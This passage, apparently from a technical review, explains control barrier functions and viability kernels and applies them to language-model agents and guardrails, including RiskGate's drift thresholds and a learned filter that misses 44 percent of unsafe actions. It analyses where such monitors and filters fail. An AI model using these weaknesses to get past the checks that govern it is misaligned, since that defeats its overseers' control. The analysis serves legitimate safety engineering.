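| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 20 | 20 | 3.7–150% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.016–0.025% |

An existing method found no invariant set for any of them, but it normally adjusts the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had to switch that off. The last column matters more because the guarantee applies only if the system starts inside the set. For the aircraft, the set is about one five-thousandth of the volume that experts wanted. The controllers were also small, with 128 neurons or fewer. Success here means only that the set is invariant, so proving safety requires a further check that it contains no unsafe states,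 with some allowance for movement between time steps.

### Computing the set on a grid

A computer can also calculate the viability kernel directly, using *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. A simple version covers the state space with a grid and gives each point a value V, initially equal to h. It then repeatedly replaces V at each point with the smaller of h at that point and the highest V that any available input can reach in one step. V becomes negative at states where every input eventually leads out of the region, so the points where V stays non-negative approximate the viability kernel.

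This method does not require guessing the form of the barrier, and it can handle networks in the dynamics because the program only evaluates them. The result is a numerical approximation, so turning it into a proof requires a bound on the grid error. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. To map the vehicle's recoverable states, Yun and colleagues evaluated 201 × 121 × 201 points, or 4.9 million. A similar resolution for the quadrotor would take about 10²² points.

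### A proof that doesn't depend on the learned policy

Yun and colleagues test individual states by simulation instead of describing the invariant set. In the braking example, the *base set* consists of the states at rest at or below 10, which can stay there with an input of 0. This set is easy to certify. The *backup policy* is full braking. To decide whether the state x = 9, v = 3 is safe, a computer simulates full braking from there. The system comes to rest at x = 9.9 after 0.6 units of time, so the starting state is safe. From x = 9, v = 5, the simulated system passes 10.

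The states that pass this test form an invariant set, because a controller can always carry out the simulated manoeuvre. The safety filter allows only inputs after which the manoeuvre still works. The backup policy can therefore be an unverified neural network. With a poor policy, fewer states pass the test, but those that pass are still safe. Chun and colleagues enlarge the base set for such filters.

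The method, published in June 2026, has two training phases. The first trains the backup policy to reach the base set quickly and safely. The second trains the controller for its task with the filter attached to its output. In the main test, the quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that would take it above a 3-metre ceiling. On one graphics processor, the first phase took 40 minutes and the second took 12.75 hours. Each decision in flight took 0.62 milliseconds.

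There were no violations in 10,000 runs. The learned backup policy could recover from 84 percent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 percent for a conventional one, and the typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained controller, none of the runs were safe. For the vehicle, they also compared the learned set with the maximal set from a Hamilton–Jacobi computation. Given a longer time to recover, the learned set covered 98.18 percent of the maximal set on the cross-section they examined.

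All of this took place in simulation, and the filter used an exact model of the dynamics. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real hardware to future work.

| Method | What it establishes | Main cost | Largest recent example here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | The inequality at all states of a polynomial model | Matrix size, non-convex search | 3 variables (Yun and colleagues) |
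| Train, then verify | Invariance for a model that contains networks | Bounds over every cell or box | 6 variables (Song and colleagues) |
| Grid | An approximate viability kernel | Exponential in the number of variables | 3 variables (Yun and colleagues) |
| Simulated backup | Safety from every state that passes the simulation | A simulation at each decision | 10 variables (Yun and colleagues) |

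A single hidden vector in a large language model has thousands of components.

### When the model is wrong

A proof that is valid for a model of a machine may not hold for the machine itself. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, says barrier functions are rarely used on real robots partly because they require a very accurate model.

Suppose the drift in the example dx/dt = 2 + u is really 2.5. The filter still applies u = 8 − x near the edge, so the true motion is

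dx/dt = 2.5 + 8 − x = 10.5 − x

and x settles at 10.5, outside the region.

The same calculation works in general. Let α(h) = ah, and suppose the true dh/dt is lower than the model's by at most ε. The filter makes the model satisfy dh/dt ≥ −ah, so the real system satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −ah − ε

Now define H = h + ε/a. It changes at the same rate as h, which gives

dH/dt ≥ −a(h + ε/a) = −aH

This is the ideal condition with H in place of h. If H starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, so the enlarged set h ≥ −ε/a is invariant. The overshoot is at most the error ε divided by a. This bound is 0.5 in the example for a = 1, 0.1 for a = 5 and 1 for a = 1/2.

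When a network models the dynamics, ε must bound its error at every state and input the system may reach. An average error on test data doesn't provide such a bound. The error may well be largest near the edge of the region if whoever collected the data avoided the edge.

If 10 is a hard limit, the designer can add the error ε to the condition and require dh/dt ≥ −ah + ε. For a = 1 and ε = 0.5, this gives u ≤ 7.5 − x, which keeps the state at or below 10 even with the higher drift. The filter now starts to intervene at 7.5 instead of 8, and if the model was right all along, the state never exceeds 9.5.

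Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a margin that designers can build in without knowing the size of the error. They consider errors in the input and write y = ‖∇h · g(x)‖ for how strongly the input affects h. One version of their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y²

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. An input error of size up to d can lower dh/dt by as much as yd. If d ≤ γ₁, the margin covers this and the original region stays invariant. For a larger d, the shortfall is greatest at y = (d − γ₁)/(2γ₂), where it equals (d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). This number then takes the place of ε in the enlarged set. So γ₁ determines how much error the original region tolerates, and γ₂ limits how fast the set grows beyond that. If the input has no limits, every control barrier function can accommodate such a margin. With limits, there may be no input strong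 enough.

### When the controller sees only an estimate

Controllers usually act on an estimate of the state. If the estimate in the example is 0.3 too low, the filter applies u = 8 − (x − 0.3), and x settles at 10.3. The overshoot is 0.3 for every a, because a steeper α also amplifies the measurement error.

Nanayakkara and colleagues treat the resulting error in the input like any other input error. If the input changes by at most K per unit change in the state, a state estimate that is off by δ changes the input by at most Kδ, and the original region stays invariant as long as Kδ ≤ γ₁. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ helps only up to a point, because large values also increase K.

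They tested the condition on a simulated robot in a corridor, with estimates that always made the robot appear safer than it was. With an ordinary barrier, the robot left the corridor at an error of only 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, it stayed near the middle of the corridor but largely stopped following its assigned path.

An older alternative, the *measurement-robust* control barrier function, requires a known bound δ on the estimation error. It adds a margin large enough for the inequality to hold at every state the estimate could represent:

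δ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ bound how fast ∇h · f, α(h) and ∇h · g change with the state. In the example, only α(h) changes, so the filter becomes u ≤ 8 − δ − x̂, where x̂ is the estimate of x. With δ = 0.3, x can approach 9.7 if the estimate is exact, 10 if it is 0.3 too low, and 9.4 if it is 0.3 too high.

The margin grows with the input, so at some states a stronger correction increases the margin as fast as it increases dh/dt. As Nanayakkara and colleagues point out, a system with an ordinary barrier may therefore have no measurement-robust one. A measurement-robust barrier also gives no guarantee once the error exceeds δ. In one of their simulations, which started slightly outside the safe set, a large enough error made the state grow without bound, while their own controller kept it bounded.

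The extra computation can be small. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports 0.57 milliseconds per step for a learned version on a quadrotor model with 12 state variables, compared with 0.47 for a standard barrier.

### When corrections come late

When a computer holds each input for a fixed interval and α(h) = ah, the longest safe interval in the example is 1/a. Raising a from 1 to 5 reduces the overshoot from model error to a fifth, but also shortens that interval from 1 to 0.2.

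A delay between measurement and correction is worse than an interval of the same length. Suppose each correction takes effect 1 unit of time after the measurement it is based on. The state passes 8 at full speed and is at 10 when the first correction takes effect. Its speed falls steadily from 2 to 0 over the next unit of time, so it peaks at 11. For a = 1, any delay longer than about 0.37 makes the state exceed 10.

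One can treat both problems as estimation errors. If the state moves at speed at most M, a measurement that is τ old is wrong by at most Mτ, so it is enough to leave a margin for an error of that size. *A Predictive and Sampled-Data Barrier Method for Safe and Efficient Quadrotor Control* (Gao, Shangguan and colleagues, 2025) adds compensation terms to the barrier condition so that the condition guarantees safety throughout each sampling interval. Yun and colleagues instead assume that the control rate is fast enough that safety at the sampling times implies safety between them.

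The table below compares the errors and their remedies for the example with a = 1. In the last two rows, x is the value the filter receives.

| Error | Highest x without a margin | Filter with a margin | Level x approaches if the error is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 2.5 instead of 2 | 10.5 | u ≤ 7.5 − x | 9.5 |
| Estimate too low by 0.3 | 10.3 | u ≤ 7.7 − x | 9.7 |
| Delay of 1 | 11 | u ≤ 7 − x | 9 |

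### Margins on a real robot

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested these margins on a tracked robot that had to avoid two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, with an error that varied along the way. Without margins, it drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed margins, it stayed safe but spent 35.8 seconds away from its reference path.

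A third controller reduced its margins when the robot seemed to be well inside the safe region. It was safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but violated the safety limit on the real robot. Daş and colleagues' own controller recalculates the margins at every step from the current error bound. It remained safe and cut the time the robot spent away from the path to 16.6 seconds. Each calculation took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available.

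The theorem behind this controller requires the largest change in the input over all states consistent with the estimate. The robot's computer approximates that maximum from sampled states, and the error bound it uses is a 95 percent confidence interval, which the true error will sometimes exceed.

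## Choosing the state variables

A barrier proof starts from a list of state variables. For a quadrotor, the list comes from physics: position, orientation and how fast each is changing. A chatbot or software agent has no such list, so the designer has to choose one. The current values of the chosen variables, together with the control input, must determine their future values. The controller must also be able to measure the variables and change them through the control input.

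### Prediction, measurement and control

Suppose a designer tracks a chatbot's "tension" x, which must stay at or below 10. In every test conversation, the tension changes by exactly the control input, so the designer writes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ

and builds a filter that permits any u ≤ 10 − x. But all the test conversations were friendly. The true rule is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + mₖ + uₖ

where m is a memory of past insults. From x = 8 with u = 0, the next value is 8 if m = 0 and 11 if m = 3. The filter permits u = 0 in both cases, and in the second the state leaves the region. The invariance theorem does not apply to x alone, because no rule gives the next x from the current x and u.

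The simplest repair is to add m to the state and require u ≤ 10 − x − m. If nobody can measure m but it stays constant, the controller can calculate it from the previous step as m = xₖ − xₖ₋₁ − uₖ₋₁, provided the interface keeps the agent's history. If m is unknown but never exceeds 3, the designer can treat it as a disturbance and require u ≤ 7 − x. If m grows with every insult, no fixed margin is enough.

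Language models have a memory, the *key-value (KV) cache*, that can cause this problem. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in the cache and uses them to process later tokens. Normally the text determines the contents of the cache, so the text is a complete state, but this stops being true when somebody alters the activations.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through the model again and added a vector associated with positive or negative feelings to its activations while it processed the passages about one zone. Finally, they stopped adding the vector and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible text was the same in every condition, and only the cache differed. In five of the seven models,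 a more positive vector made the model more likely to choose the altered zone.

A barrier controller that corrects hidden vectors also changes the cache. Unless the system rebuilds the cache without the corrections, a proof that treats the text as the state omits a variable that the controller changes.

Which state variables can be measured depends on the observer's access to the model. A system is *observable* if its outputs over time determine its state. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) examined whether someone who sees only a model's text could identify the hidden trajectory behind it, for instance when the system prompt is secret. It studied four types of model and found that none were observable. For one type with memory, the largest group of indistinguishable trajectories made up about 80 percent of the total for GPT-2 and 30 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. A company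 that runs a model can read the activations directly, but a customer who receives only text cannot, and so cannot run a filter on the hidden state.

Some variables are easy to measure but impossible to control. For example, no correction to a chatbot can lower the number of hostile messages it has already received. For such a variable, the term in the barrier condition that contains the control input u is zero, and it stays zero in all higher derivatives. Any bound on the variable therefore has to hold regardless of the control input.

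### Gubernaut

A program that stores its own state variables can measure them exactly. Sharma's controller, Gubernaut, stores equilibrium, arousal and perseveration, scaled to add up to 1. Equilibrium stands for calm, evidence-based conversation, and arousal for reactivity. Perseveration stands for being stuck in a loop and depends on how repetitive recent messages are. Arousal changes by g·P − d each turn, where P is the intensity of a hostile message multiplied by the strength of its negative valence. Sharma does not publish g and d. With made-up values of 0.3 and 0.08, an insult with intensity 0.9 and valence −0.8 raises arousal by about 0.14, before any clipping or scaling. An equally intense apology has a P of 0, so it lowers arousal by 0.08.

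The first version of the rule used intensity alone, so arousal rose even when the user apologised. Adding valence fixed this, but valence measures tone, not intent, so a manipulative message in a warm tone still counts as friendly.

Sharma calls each combination of an instruction and a limit on randomness a *posture*:

| Posture | When it applies | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No other posture applies | Deliberate calmly from the evidence |
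| Inhibit | Arousal is high, or a single message is intensely hostile | Respond to the evidence and do not mirror the hostility |
| Reground | Repetition passes a threshold | Drop the current frame and find a new angle |
| Recovery window | For a fixed number of turns after Inhibit, if the current message is not hostile | Treat the tension as over and engage afresh |

The rule for arousal contains no control input. A posture changes the reply, which can affect arousal only through the user's next message. The proven bound on arousal therefore comes entirely from the clipping and scaling, and it holds whatever the chatbot writes.

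The three variables also don't fully determine the posture. The recovery window depends on the number of turns since the last Inhibit episode, so two conversations with identical arousal can receive different instructions. Sharma added the window after a test in which arousal had recovered but the replies had not. Presumably the language model was still reacting to the earlier hostility, which remained in the conversation history.

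Sharma tested whether the controller makes replies calmer by running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 with and without it. The tests were 17 single messages, most of them provocations, and five scripted conversations of ten turns. All four models then rated every reply for reactivity on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 16 combinations of writer and judge.

On the single messages, the controlled replies were calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had set a target of all 16 in advance, so the result narrowly missed it. The average reduction was 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61 for Opus, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm without the controller.

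In two of the scripted conversations, the user attacks for four turns and then apologises. Arousal rose during the attack and fell afterwards, for example from 0.345 to 0.280 to 0.207 with Gemini. This mostly confirms that the program follows its own rule. The scores of the controlled replies, which were 2 or lower on every turn after the attack ended, are better evidence about behaviour.

These tests don't establish that the state variables calm the model. The comparison model had a plain assistant prompt, and Sharma has not yet tested a model with a fixed instruction to stay calm. A software fault during development suggests that such an instruction might do much to calm the model. The fault dropped the valence signal, so P was always zero and the Inhibit posture never engaged, but the system still passed its test. Sharma attributes the calm in that run to the default posture, the description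 of itself that the model receives, and the lower randomness.

### Valence, arousal and dominance

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gives a chatbot an emotional state a with three components: valence, arousal and dominance. After each turn, a word-list program estimates the emotional tone of the dialogue, â. The state then moves towards this estimate with some momentum:

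uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here u is the velocity of the emotional state, not a control input, and μ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the momentum. The program writes the current values of a into the language model's prompt.

With momentum, the current value of a is not enough to determine its next value. Suppose μ = 0.8 and both the valence and its estimate are 0.9. The valence stays at 0.9 if the velocity is 0, but rises to 1.06 at the next step if the velocity is 0.2. A proof about this system therefore has to include the velocity as a state variable.

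The estimates of valence lie between −1 and 1, but that range is not invariant for valence itself. With μ = 0.8 and a constant estimate of 1, valence climbs from 0 to about 1.48 after six turns before falling. If the estimates vary in the worst way, it can get close to 2.8. One can prove 2.8 as a bound because the rule is linear and its oscillations die out, but Subaharan's paper contains no such proof.

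Subaharan tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on a fixed 25-turn philosophical conversation that turned adversarial at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan ran each condition five times and defined "recovery" as valence becoming positive again after its lowest point.

| Condition | Runs that recovered | Mean recovery turn | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | – | 0 |
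| μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 4.36 |
| μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 6.85 |
| μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | – | 21.19 |

Hysteresis is the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve. Subaharan concludes that momentum makes the agent's emotions more persistent, and that too much momentum prevents recovery.

The update rule explains much of this. At μ = 0 it reduces to aₜ₊₁ = âₜ, so the state is a copy of the last estimate. Any advantage over the condition with no stored state must come from putting that number into the prompt. At μ = 0.95 a disturbed state oscillates with a period of about 28 turns, which is longer than the conversation.

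Recovery and hysteresis are also properties of the stored number. The evidence that this number affects the text comes from a preliminary check, in which Subaharan kept the prompt fixed, varied the values, and saw differences in tone and assertiveness. The design regulates a chatbot's style, and neither the rule nor the tests support a safety guarantee.

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) also gives a virtual companion an emotional state, but does not rely on that state for safety. A separate check screens the companion's outputs for violent, sexual or biased content and for responses that might harm the user emotionally.

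### Viability variables

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes state variables modelled on interoception, the body's sensing of its own condition. These *viability variables* describe whether an agent can keep operating. Examples are its remaining energy, the strain on its motors, its temperature and its uncertainty. Each has a preferred range, and they change according to

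vₜ₊₁ = f(vₜ, aₜ, sₜ) + εₜ

where aₜ is the agent's action, sₜ the state of its surroundings and εₜ a random term. Unlike arousal in Gubernaut, these variables respond directly to what the agent does. A robot can recharge its battery or rest a motor.

The agent learns from a reward that includes a penalty for leaving the preferred ranges:

reward = task reward − λ · c(v)

Here c(v) adds up the deviations, and λ sets their weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting this penalty may stop task success from compensating for severe internal instability, but that is ensured only if the penalty outweighs every reward the agent could earn. If a delivery earns 10 points and draining the battery subtracts 4, the agent still gains 6 points by draining the battery to make the delivery.

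The preferred range may also contain states from which no action can keep the system in range. A robot whose battery must stay above 20 percent can be at 21 percent and too far from its charger to reach it in time. Proving that the system stays in range would require the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which it can do so, and a bound on the random term. Candia-Rivera's equations provide neither, so the viability variables regulate behaviour but are not guaranteed to stay in range.

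The framework also leaves open how the variables affect behaviour. They can change how randomly the agent explores, and Candia-Rivera allows that an agent in poor condition might become more cautious or might search more widely for a remedy. The review proposes tests comparing agents with and without the variables, measuring how often each leaves its safe ranges and how fast it recovers from disturbances.

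### Variables read from activations

Researchers can also look for state variables that a network already has. They typically find a direction in activation space and measure how far the hidden vector extends along it. Examples include emotion features and the "Assistant Axis", which measures how closely a model keeps to its assistant persona. Such a variable is part of the computation that produces the output, but the label researchers give it is a hypothesis that they have to test, along with its effect on behaviour. A designed variable has a known definition, so only its effect needs testing.

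Berg and Kaiser built their valence direction from short first-person passages, 224 about states such as contentment and relief and 224 about states such as dread and frustration. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then removed the ten directions along which activations varied most in neutral text.

The resulting vector could have represented something other than valence, so they ran several checks. When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. In those models, directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects than the valence direction.

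The vector seems to mark a zone as good or bad for anyone, rather than represent the model's own mood. In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Altering the activations during Maya's visits changed the model's choice about as much as altering them during its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested.

The effect of a direction on behaviour can also change with training. Berg and Kaiser compared successive versions of the model OLMo-2-32B. The valence direction was nearly the same in all of them, but it had little influence on choices until a training stage called direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the preferred one. A bound on this variable would therefore have different consequences before and after that stage.

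Even if a direction's meaning is well tested, its current value may not be enough to predict its next value, which also depends on the thousands of other components of the hidden vector.

### Decision variables and the machine in one system

One response to missing variables is to put everything that affects the future into a single state. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) does this for AI agents that control machines. The state combines the machine's physical state x with the agent's memory, the parameters θ it adapts, the controller it has selected, the way it has arranged its tools, and its current goal. Eslami and Yu distinguish five levels of agency, from an agent that follows a fixed policy to one that can revise its own goals.

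Their first theorem covers an agent that adapts parameters and switches between controllers. It uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which measures roughly the squared distance of the machine from its target. The theorem assumes that:

- With the controller and parameters fixed, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ.
- Adapting the parameters at speed up to ρ reduces this rate by at most Lρ, where L measures how sensitive V is to them.
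- Each switch of controller multiplies V by at most ν, because each controller has its own V.

If the agent switches once every τ seconds on average, then after T seconds V is at most a constant times

ν^(T/τ) · e^(−(γ − Lρ)T)

This shrinks to zero if γ > Lρ and

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

So an agent that adapts faster must switch less often. In Eslami and Yu's numerical example, γ is 0.609, ν is 2.2 and L is 0.8. Without adaptation, the agent must average at least 1.30 seconds between switches. With ρ = 0.15 it must average at least 1.61 seconds, and above ρ = 0.76 no waiting time is long enough.

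Eslami and Yu extend this to a "stability budget":

γ > Lρ + L_d η + βδ + ln ν₁/τ₁ + ln ν₂/τ₂

The terms on the right are the amounts of the budget used by adapting parameters, revising goals, delays of total length δ, switching controllers and rearranging tools. In the example β is 2.5, so a delay of 0.24 seconds alone uses up the whole budget. A language model that takes a second to respond would be far too slow for this machine.

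The simulated system had two physical variables and no language model. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the penalties added up to 0.39, and the system settled at its target. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, they added up to 5.27, and the system diverged.

The constants in the example are estimates and may not be valid bounds. Eslami and Yu report the observed limit on switching without delay as about 1.2 seconds in one place and about 1.35 in another. If the second figure is right, the system was unstable at some waiting times that the formula permits.

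The theorem behind the full budget is also flawed as printed, because it requires V to be positive whenever θ is non-zero and also to decay towards zero while θ is held fixed. Both conditions can hold only if θ is zero, and the goal variables cause the same problem. The argument works if V measures only the physical state and the memory, much as V in the first theorem measures only the physical state.

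Even with this repair, the result does not provide a guarantee on the agent's internal state. The first theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded invariant set, which has to be proved separately. It shows that the machine eventually approaches its target, but the machine may pass through an unsafe state on the way. Eslami and Yu also note that constants such as L may be hard to bound when a language model makes the decisions.

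## Setting the admissible region

After choosing the state variables, a designer must specify which of their values are acceptable. A region that looks sensible can contain states from which the system will leave it whatever the controller does, and sometimes this is true of every state in the region.

### States that cannot stay inside

In the running example, dx/dt = 2 + u with x ≤ 10, holding the state at the edge requires u = −2. If the control input can only lie between −1 and 1, x rises by at least 1 per unit of time, even at u = −1. A state that starts at 0 therefore reaches the limit after 10 units at the latest and then passes it. Every other state in the region eventually leaves it too.

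A safety filter can't fix this. With h = 10 − x, the filter requires u ≤ 8 − x. When x exceeds 9, no available input is that low, so h no longer qualifies as a control barrier function under the definition in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*.

Often only part of the region is lost. Suppose the drift grows with the state, so that dx/dt = x/5 + u, with the same limits on u. At x = 5, an input of −1 exactly cancels the drift. Below 5 the controller can hold the state where it is, but above 5 the state rises even at full correction. Starting from 6, it crosses 10 after about 8 units of time, even with u = −1 throughout.

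The viability kernel is the part of the region from which a controller can keep the state inside the region forever. Here it is therefore x ≤ 5. In the example with constant drift and weak inputs, it is empty.

One can compute the kernel by starting with the whole region and repeatedly deleting states from which failure is unavoidable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A spaceship occupies one of five heights, of which state 5 is a crash, and gravity gets stronger near the ground. At each step the spaceship can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths.

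1. Delete state 5, since it is a failure.
2. From state 4, every action leads to state 5, so delete state 4.
3. From state 3, one action keeps the ship where it is. States 1 and 2 also have actions that avoid the deleted states, so the procedure stops.

The kernel is {1, 2, 3}. At state 4 the ship has not crashed yet, but it certainly will. At state 3 it can hover forever but never climb back up.

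The same procedure empties the region in the running example. With whole-number states from 0 to 10, steps of length 1 and u = −1, the first round deletes 10 because the next state would be 11. The second deletes 9, and after eleven rounds no states are left.

An action taken in a viable state can still lead to failure, so *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) works with pairs of states and actions. Its algorithm deletes every pair that leads out of the current set of states, then every state that has no pairs left, and repeats. A safety filter can use the remaining pairs to decide which actions to allow.

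For continuous states, the procedure runs on a grid, much as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that it always ends on a finite grid, but the direction of the approximation error matters, because stopping early keeps states from which the system cannot avoid eventually violating the constraints. For dx/dt = x/5 + u, the true boundary is 5, but a computation with a horizon of 5 time units keeps every state up to 6.84, and a horizon of 10 keeps every state up to 5.68. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) states the general rule that sets computed for a finite horizon contain the kernel, while the kernel contains any set that the system can stay inside from every starting point in that set.

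A coarse grid can cause the same error. The standard algorithm approximates the kernel from outside, so its result generally includes some points that don't belong to the kernel, according to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017). *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that for discrete-time systems, the computed set may wrongly include some states and leave out others, and may therefore classify unsafe states as safe. A safety proof needs a set guaranteed to lie inside the kernel.

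### Limits from engineering and law

The kernel depends on the region someone declares first. For machines, that region usually comes from what the equipment can withstand. *Safe-SDL* (2026) applies this approach to laboratories in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. It describes the region with a list of inequalities, cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, on a state that includes temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of materials and progress through a procedure. Some limits protect equipment, while others keep incompatible chemicals apart, keep robot arms out of certain spaces, or encode regulations such as a fire code's cap on stored chemicals.

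Only some of these limits suit a barrier function. A maximum temperature gives a smooth h that a controller can monitor as the reactor heats up. A ban on making a controlled substance is yes-or-no and has no gradient, so software has to check it before the experiment begins. *Safe-SDL* combines barrier functions near the hardware with a check of the whole plan in simulation beforehand.

The simulation matters because it can detect doomed states. In one case the paper describes, an AI planner proposed adding all of a catalyst to a reaction at once. Just after the injection the temperature would still have been normal, but the simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, beyond what the reactor's cooling could handle. The software rejected the plan and prompted the planner to add the catalyst more slowly. The revised plan added it drop by drop over 30 minutes and stayed within the limits.

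Combining limits can also create doomed states. Suppose an operator can cool a vessel only by adding cold solvent. A controller can satisfy either the temperature limit or the volume limit alone, but when the vessel is both hot and full, no input satisfies both. *Safe-SDL* requires all the barrier conditions to hold at once and assumes the controls have enough influence for that, which someone still has to prove for each laboratory.

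### Thresholds tuned at run time

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses statistics of recent behaviour to define an admissible region for software agents that make payments or approve loans. Such agents have no physical limit, such as a melting point, that could set the region. The paper's program, RiskGate, measures how far an agent's recent transactions and tool calls have drifted from a reference pattern, how differently the agent treats groups of customers, and how unstable RiskGate's own learned settings have become. The agent is inside the region when each measure is below its threshold.

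RiskGate sets the drift threshold by simulating 5,000 samples of normal behaviour and choosing a level that only 0.5 percent of them exceed. Such a threshold separates usual from unusual behaviour, so if the reference pattern was already harmful, the agent can continue it and remain inside the region.

A learning algorithm then adjusts the drift thresholds according to how past decisions turned out. It receives +1.5 for correctly blocking an action, +0.5 for correctly allowing one, −1 for a missed anomaly and −2 for a false alarm. The correct decision therefore scores 2.5 more than the wrong one, whether the action is anomalous or normal. Blocking has the higher expected reward only when an anomaly is more likely than not, so the rewards favor allowing a payment with a 40 percent chance of being fraudulent. This doesn't fit Marín and Chaudhary's description of the rewards as conservative.

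Another component, called the Autopilot, can tighten thresholds or stop the agent but can never loosen a threshold. This protects against an attacker who tries to get the thresholds raised until abnormal behaviour passes as normal. However, tightening can put the state outside the region even though the state hasn't changed, as when a threshold drops from 10 to 7 while the state is at 8. Thresholds that have become too strict stay that way until a human operator or the slower learning algorithm relaxes them.

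Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel of this system is not empty. They can do so because they count "stopped" as an admissible state and always allow the Autopilot to stop the agent. In the running example with weak inputs, adding a switch that freezes x and counting "switched off" as admissible would likewise expand the kernel from the empty set to the whole region. Marín and Chaudhary call their theorem deliberately weak. The agent could stay within the thresholds without stopping only if tightening worked faster than the agent drifted, which they leave as an assumption.

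RiskGate also tries to predict when the agent will leave the region. It combines the margins into a weighted average and extends the average's recent trend to zero. In a worked example with assumed numbers, a loan agent increasingly rejects applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, RiskGate predicts that the agent will leave the region in 1,219 more, but the fairness limit is only 181 applications away, because large margins on other limits raise the average. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, though a late warning errs on the dangerous side. In their example, a separate limit on unequal treatment triggers the correction at application 300. They have not yet tested RiskGate empirically.

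### Regions learned from labels and outcomes

A classifier can also learn the region from examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Silvestre and colleagues learned their toxicity region this way, and others have learned regions from labelled activations. Such labels usually describe the present state or the next step, so a state that leads unavoidably to an unsafe one may still be labelled "safe".

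Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, start from consequences instead. They define failure as a set of world states, such as collisions or an overspent budget, and use a function ℓ(s) that is positive outside this set and negative inside. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The agent doesn't have access to the world state s, only to a latent state z computed from its recent observations and actions. The value of z is

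V(z) = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ(sₜ) )

The value V(z) measures the closest the system ever comes to failure from latent state z if the agent does its best to avoid it. The latent safe set, where V(z) ≥ 0, is a viability kernel expressed in the agent's own representation. This set is meaningful only if z captures enough about the world.

To approximate this value, Pandya and colleagues train a small language model by trial and error in a simulator. The model learns a score Q for each action a in each latent state, using the rule

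Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ and z′ are the next states and γ is 0.99. The minimum passes bad news backwards. If every action available in z′ leads to failure, the action that led to z′ also gets a low score, much as the spaceship's state 4 disappears after state 5. The learned score then does two jobs. If the score of the agent's proposed action is positive, the guardrail lets it through. Otherwise the guardrail substitutes a fallback, the action with the highest score.

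**Driving.** In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. The model reads a text description of the scene and chooses whether to steer left, right or straight on. For this task, the training rule also includes reaching the far end of the road. The car has only three state variables, so Pandya and colleagues could train a near-ideal filter on the true state for comparison. Each filter in the table did the driving itself. An action counts as safe if the filter's own recovery succeeds afterwards.

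| Filter | Reached the goal | Failed | Safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |

The filter with access to the true state still failed in 13.2 percent of runs, perhaps because some runs began in states where failure was unavoidable. The learned guardrail performed nearly as well, but its admissible region was too wide. It missed 44 percent of unsafe actions because it overestimated its ability to recover. GPT-5, which had no training for the task, erred in the other direction and rejected nearly every action.

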